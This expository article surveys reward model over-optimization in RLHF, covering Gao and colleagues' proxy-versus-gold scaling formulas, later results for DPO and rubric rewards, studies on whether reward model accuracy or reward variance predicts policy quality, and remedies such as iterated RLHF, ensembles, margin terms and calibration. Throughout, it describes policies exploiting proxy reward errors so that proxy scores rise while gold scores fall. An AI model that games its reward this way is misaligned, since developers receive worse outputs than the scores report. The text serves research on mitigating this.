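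1. The gold model, InstructGPT's reward model with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher.
2. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs.
3. They optimized the responses of a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.
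4. They scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d).

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain in gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about n = 1,400. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

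Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started higher, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, but it reached a higher peak gold score.

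Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their experiment also leaves out errors in human labels, which can be wrong when, for instance, a response only looks correct. A policy trained on human comparisons could therefore do worse than these curves suggest.

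### Measurements since then

Over-optimization also occurs when training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting the objective for length did not remove over-optimization and may have made it worse.

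*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for grading each response. In a run on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72 percent. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects over-optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K. Raising M from a thousand to a million doubles ln M, so it increases the achievable gain by at most about 41 percent. The KL limit should grow in proportion to ln M, because a tighter limit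 wastes some of the data and a looser one risks over-optimization.

They tested the rule for M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, the plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, and growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1 percent. The test therefore strongly supports sharply diminishing returns but hardly distinguishes between the two logarithmic formulas. The theory also assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the compared pairs, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalizes to new responses.

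### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which is 1 minus its pairwise error. Several experiments suggest that this accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling much better than those of reinforcement learning.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. For most prompts, the model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time. The ties category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. This category therefore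 tests the size of score differences as well as their order.

Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at choosing the best of 16 responses. They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy by reinforcement learning. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks, and a comparable DPO model had reached 60.3. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the DPO model's level. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different base model from the policy or had learned from different prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model.

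Smaller studies also find that a reward model's accuracy doesn't fully predict the quality of the resulting policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of quite different quality, and that accuracy is more informative for best-of-n. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the top models' scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the policies they trained. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative judges with similar benchmark scores. The policy trained with one kept improving, while the performance of the policy trained with the other collapsed, even though the reward rose steadily in both runs.

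*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. The evidence is limited because the experiments used small T5 models and one dataset, and scored the policies with other reward models that were only 70 to 78 percent accurate.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when it scores above the policy's average. If all the responses a policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The paper measures this spread with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. It proves that the time needed for a given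 improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long.

The experiments used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and treated an existing reward model as the true reward. They tested the idea with reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's responses and other models' responses, and with a version of the true reward whose scores were compressed without changing their order. All the scores were first put on a common scale, since doubling scores quadruples their variance.

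| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to have high accuracy but low variance, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. Accuracy matters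 more in longer runs, where a learned reward model's benefit levels off sooner and the true reward may start to fall.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of a reward model's wrong scores do no harm and others help. In the paper's simplest setting, the push on a response is its probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. Suppose a policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time, gets it half right 50 percent of the time and otherwise fails. If the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.26. The push is 0.0074 for the right answer and 0.12 for the half-right one, so training mostly reinforces half-right answers. Scoring half-right answers 0 is an error, but then only the right answer gets an upward push.

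Wrong scores for responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect, though this becomes less true as training continues. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best responses determines the outcome. Search researchers favored NDCG over pairwise error for a similar reason.

Accuracy can also be measured for the policy itself, as the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. Chen, Malladi and their co-authors found that well-known models trained on preferences, including Llama 2 7B Chat, had accuracies below 60 percent on most common datasets. DPO rarely corrected pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly, and had corrected fewer than 10 percent of them when the loss on held-out data was lowest.

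This is because the DPO loss rewards a change relative to the starting model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model makes the worse response e^20 times as likely as the better one, which is possible for long texts. The loss on that pair must fall from 0.693 to 0.127 before the better response becomes more likely. A policy can still improve without reversing such pairs. Early in training, the policy's win rate rose along with its ranking accuracy, but later the accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

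### Remedies and their measured effects

Collecting fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses directly addresses the shift away from the training data. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × ln k to the gold score if a and b stayed constant. Since ln k is 0.69 for two rounds, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four, each extra round adds less than the one before.

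*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a small policy and a gold reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimization decreased each round, though a little remained after the fourth. For most methods, the gains in gold score shrank after the third round. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

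An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) considers using the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. If three models score a response 4, 1 and 1, and the 4 is an error, the average is 2 and the lowest score is 1, so using the lowest score rewards the policy less for exploiting the error. Wolf and colleagues describe the improvements from ensembles in that work as limited. Taking the lowest score cannot help when every model has learned the same mistake, which is likely if they all trained on the same comparisons.

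A margin term makes the pairwise loss depend on how strongly one response is preferred. *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's version, which replaces the score difference d in the logistic loss with d − m, where m is larger for stronger preferences. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, two responses rated 5 and 2 have a margin of 3. A score difference of 3 then gives a loss of 0.693 instead of 0.049, so training continues to push the scores apart. Meta found that the margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear winner but also pushed scores towards two extremes. The extreme scores would matter little to a search engine, but they make a policy favor high-scoring responses more strongly unless β also rises.

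*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that adding a margin to all the data improved preference modeling, but adding it only to strong preferences brought only minor gains. Meta later dropped the margin term because its benefit shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Calibration adjusts the scores so that the probabilities they imply match how often people prefer each response. Gao and colleagues did this by multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant, because labels that always favor the higher gold score make a proxy overconfident. They did this after the experiments to make the scores comparable, so their experiments did not test whether calibration improves a policy. Multiplying by a constant cannot correct a wrong order, and halving every score changes the best policy in the same way as doubling β.
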